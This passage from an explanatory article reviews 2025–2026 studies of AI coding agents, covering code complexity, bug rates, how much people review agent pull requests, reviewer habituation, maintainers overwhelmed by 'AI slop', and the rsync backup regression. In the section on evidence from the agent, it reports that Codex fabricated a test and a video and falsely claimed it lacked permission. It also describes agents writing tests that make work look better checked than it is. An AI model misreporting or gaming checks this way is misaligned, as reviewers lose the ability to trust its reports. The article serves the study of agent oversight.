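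More code usually means more warnings, so the researchers adjusted for the size of each project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier analysis of Cursor, attributed much of the increase in warnings to faster growth, but found that complexity rose even after adjusting for that growth. Neither comparison was a randomized trial. Some repositories in the 2026 analysis already differed from their comparison group before they adopted agents, so it is less certain that the agents caused the change.

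The average also hides differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which of these repositories contained shared instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards or a CLAUDE.md file. In repositories where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and 27% with them. Both groups sped up by similar amounts.

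The instructions may have helped, or disciplined teams may be more likely to write them. Either way, they are a weak sign of supervision, since a team can add an instruction file and never look at what the agents produce. In a separate sample of company repositories, teams had never changed about 74% of their AI configuration files after adding them. A 27% rise is still large, so this evidence gives little support to "without any compromise" as a description of the typical project in 2025, though the most careful engineers may have managed it.

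The evidence on bugs is less consistent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured how often merged code needed a fix within 30 days. It compared agent pull requests, mostly from Codex, Devin and Copilot, with human ones from the first half of 2025. Human annotators and an LLM judged whether each later change repaired the earlier one. About 3.7% of the agents' merged changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of the human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

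The difference is meaningful, but both rates are low, at about 37 fixes per 1,000 changes compared with 23. In about 70% of the pull requests that fixed agents' code, the agent that had written the faulty change also opened the fix, so people didn't have to write most of the repairs.

Other methods produced results more favourable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) searched for commits whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced the repaired code back to the change that introduced the problem. By this measure, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to cause bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted, or undid, Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reverted those by OpenHands, another agent, 34% more often.

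The keyword search is cruder than checking each fix, because programmers also write "fix" when they correct a typo. All of these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and people may give agents easier jobs. Agents probably didn't make merged code much buggier in 2025, but they tended to leave projects with more complicated code. That makes the projects harder to maintain, and it could take much longer than 30 days to cause trouble.

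### How much of the code people review

Merge rates are weak evidence of quality unless someone has looked at the code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reported that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests, with rates ranging from 43% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour. Some of those changes were probably trivial, and people may have merged others simply because they trusted the agent.

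Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the reviews of the same number of agent pull requests, again from 2025. They found no recorded review of any kind for 61% of them. For a fairer comparison, they also looked at repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests. These are the shares of all pull requests, calculated from their counts:

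| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Human reviewers only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

In the shared repositories, a person took part in reviewing about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a human had written them. Much open-source code is merged without a recorded human review, so agents don't fully explain the low rate. But the table overstates the human oversight of agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in those repositories were commands to an AI tool, such as asking it to fix the formatting, compared with under 2% of those on human pull requests.

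GitHub's records also don't show all human review. A developer may start an agent, read every line of its diff and merge it without leaving a comment.

Review seems to have become more common since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human pull requests. The table gives a very different figure for human pull requests, so the two research teams must have chosen different kinds of projects or counted reviews differently.

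For 40% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 22% of human pull requests. This is self-review if the developer counts as the author, but it is the supervision Karpathy recommends if the agent does. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of who counts as the author can by itself reverse the conclusion about whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's.

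A recorded review may also have been only a quick look. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. They approved 28% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42% in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

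The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their work. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests to Yu and colleagues that people were getting used to approving. Willison had worried about the same thing in his own work. The two trends are compatible because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

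The median time between a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, most likely because the queue was longer. One possible remedy is to have AI review the code too. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied what happened when projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. People's pull requests got through review faster, but submissions jumped and maintainers had more to review overall. Human contributions later declined, while the increase in pull requests from bots lasted, and those took longer to review and merge.

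AI reviewers may not save much human attention per pull request either. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 68% of those that only people reviewed and 45% of those that only AI reviewed. Maintainers may have reviewed the more promising ones themselves, so the gap doesn't prove that AI reviews are bad. But the paper also found that much of the AI feedback on unmerged pull requests gave the author little to act on.

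Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they didn't reject AI-written code on principle. They wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor skipped.

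### Evidence from the agent itself

A reviewer who can't read everything might ask the agent to prove that its work is right, but the agent can fake the proof, as Codex did with the video of a bug it made for Luu. He had asked for a video made in the project's real test environment, and Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission to make one there. It also told him that a test had confirmed which change caused the bug. Luu checked by hand only because something felt wrong.

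The agent produced the test, the video and the explanation to support its own claim, so the three together were little better than one. Useful evidence has to come from something the agent can't arrange, such as the real program running on a machine the reviewer controls. The same applies to the agent's report on Karpathy's home-camera dashboard.

Luu is comfortable releasing code that no person has reviewed, because he spent a decade at Centaur, a processor design company with no code review by default. Its 20 or so designers worked with about as many test engineers. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, most of them on new, randomly generated cases. By his account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

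Centaur's example seriously challenges the idea that unread code is only for throwaway work, since a processor is far from a weekend project. But Centaur put a little over half of its effort into testing, by Luu's estimate, and people designed both the chips and the tests. A company that stops reading code without putting similar effort into testing is copying only the easier part of Centaur's method.

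In his experience, agents can't yet supply the other half by themselves. He found that the tests they write by default range from worthless to marginally useful. When he asked them for programs that generate random tests, the programs quickly found real bugs but missed basic cases a person would have covered. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, described the usual standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." An agent that writes both the code and the tests can therefore make a pull request look better checked than it is.

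### Whether reviewers still understand the code

To review a change, a programmer has to understand the system around it, and programmers used to gain much of that understanding by writing the code. If agents write the code and people skim it, reviewers may gradually become less able to notice problems. Osmani's term for this, "comprehension debt", is now common.

The evidence here is mostly testimony. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used LLMs to help analyse 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, and included comprehension debt in a theory of how agents affect code review. They propose that the effect depends on a team's expertise and how it organizes its reviews. They leave the theory for others to test, since people who write about AI online aren't typical and some of the posts may be AI-written. Karpathy's remark that he was starting to lose the ability to write code by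 hand is also testimony, and he had far more skill to lose than a beginner does.

Mentors in open-source projects also say they used to learn from a newcomer's mistakes what that person had misunderstood, and could then explain it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who said that an LLM now hides those misunderstandings, and another who felt that reviewing had become "free work for robots". If newcomers don't learn from review, projects will eventually have fewer people who can do it, but a year or two of data is too little to show this yet.

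### The "slopacolypse"

Soon after Karpathy forecast a "slopacolypse" for 2026, GitHub acknowledged that low-quality AI contributions were overwhelming maintainers. In February it compared the influx to the "Eternal September" of 1993, when a permanent stream of new users began to overwhelm Usenet's online forums. It gave maintainers new controls, including a setting that lets only approved collaborators open pull requests.

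Some projects had already changed how they handled submissions. In January curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports after six years. The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz and colleagues. Ghostty, a terminal program, required contributors to disclose their use of AI and to understand the code they submitted. One maintainer complained that rejecting AI submissions "takes more time than just writing the code".

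Afroz and colleagues also compared pull requests to 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a prediction based on earlier trends. Projects received more pull requests than predicted and merged a smaller share. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% below the prediction. AI is the obvious candidate to explain the change, but the method can't separate its effect from that of everything else that happened that year.

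The best count of slop is much smaller than the word "slopacolypse" suggests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop, and found 1,786 up to July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to a peak of 342 in May, and was still 335 in July.

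Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any pull requests that maintainers called slop, and half of those repositories had fewer than five. Two projects, Hugging Face's transformers library and a Python tool called click, had 42% of them. Many maintainers must close bad pull requests without calling them slop, so the true number is higher. Maintainers can also be wrong about what is slop, and some said only that the code looked like AI to them.

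Karpathy was right about the direction and, for a few projects, the scale. But most popular repositories don't seem to have had a flood that their maintainers labeled. These counts also cover only GitHub, one of several places he named.

### The "vibe slop" warning and rsync

Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, two programmers who helped make agents popular, built Pi, the part of the personal agent OpenClaw that runs the model and its tools. In May 2026 they warned in the Wall Street Journal about "vibe slop", software from people who prompt an AI instead of doing the hard work of design and testing. Mims (2026), in *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, reported their view that the harm extends beyond bad pull requests, because many companies are getting work done faster now but will face bugs, outages and security holes later.

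Both of them use AI for drudge work. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes Ronacher's account of once being so hooked on it that he lost sleep and spent two months "excessively prompting", building tools he didn't end up using.

Zechner's main example was Claude Code, which he called one of the most broken programs he had ever used. He complained that its display flickered, it used too much memory and it kept gaining features, and he blamed its developers' use of AI. Catherine Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, told Mims that the display flickered because the team moved quickly and put new features first, and that the problem was largely fixed. Both explanations could be true, since AI lets a team move that quickly. Neither person is neutral, since Zechner makes a competing tool and Wu's company sells Claude Code.

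The companies agreed with the critics about review more than the headline suggests. Rohan Varma, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said that engineers could have Codex check its own code, but that anyone who assumes this will work out of the box will probably be disappointed. He said OpenAI's human engineers are still responsible for reviewing the code for critical systems with millions of users.

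The studies of repositories partly support Zechner and Ronacher. Rising complexity is the kind of problem that would hurt a company later, but the differences in bugs are modest and inconsistent, and don't show a general collapse in quality. Zechner and Ronacher's claim that software has become much buggier is an impression, though Luu shares it.

Andrew Tridgell, the developer of rsync, a program for copying files and making backups, gave a better reply than the companies did. Two days before the Wall Street Journal article, he released a new version, and several users reported that their incremental backups, which copy only what has changed, no longer worked. They found dozens of recent commits by "tridge and claude" in the project's history and blamed the AI. One of them posted an obscene complaint on GitHub that spread widely.

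Tridgell answered in a blog post. OSnews reported that he had received more AI-generated security reports than he could handle and had decided that rsync needed much stronger defences. He wanted far more thorough tests on more kinds of computer, deliberate searches for security holes, and extra layers of protection in the code. He called this a huge amount of work, and he is retired and would rather be sailing. He used AI to help with the tests and the protective code. He told people who dismissed LLMs as making everything up that they were out of date, because software engineering had "changed dramatically in the last few months".

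Zechner and Ronacher were criticising people who use AI to avoid testing, whereas Tridgell used it to do more testing on a program he knows very well. His approach is close to what Karpathy means by agentic engineering. Tridgell's case also shows that AI can create work for a maintainer and then help him do it.

It doesn't show that the result was free of compromise, since some people's backups stopped working. Claude's name on a commit doesn't prove that Claude wrote the faulty lines, and programmers were breaking software while tightening security long before LLMs. But the users had no say in the experiment, and a gap in a backup program's tests can leave them without working backups.

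Ryabitsev-Prime, who posts on a social network for Linux kernel developers, thanked Tridgell for speaking up but warned that the industry was starting to depend on companies whose models produce code that "we don't have the bandwidth to fully own and understand". Tridgell can judge what Claude adds to rsync because he knew the program before Claude changed it, but whoever takes over from him will have to learn it with those additions already in place.
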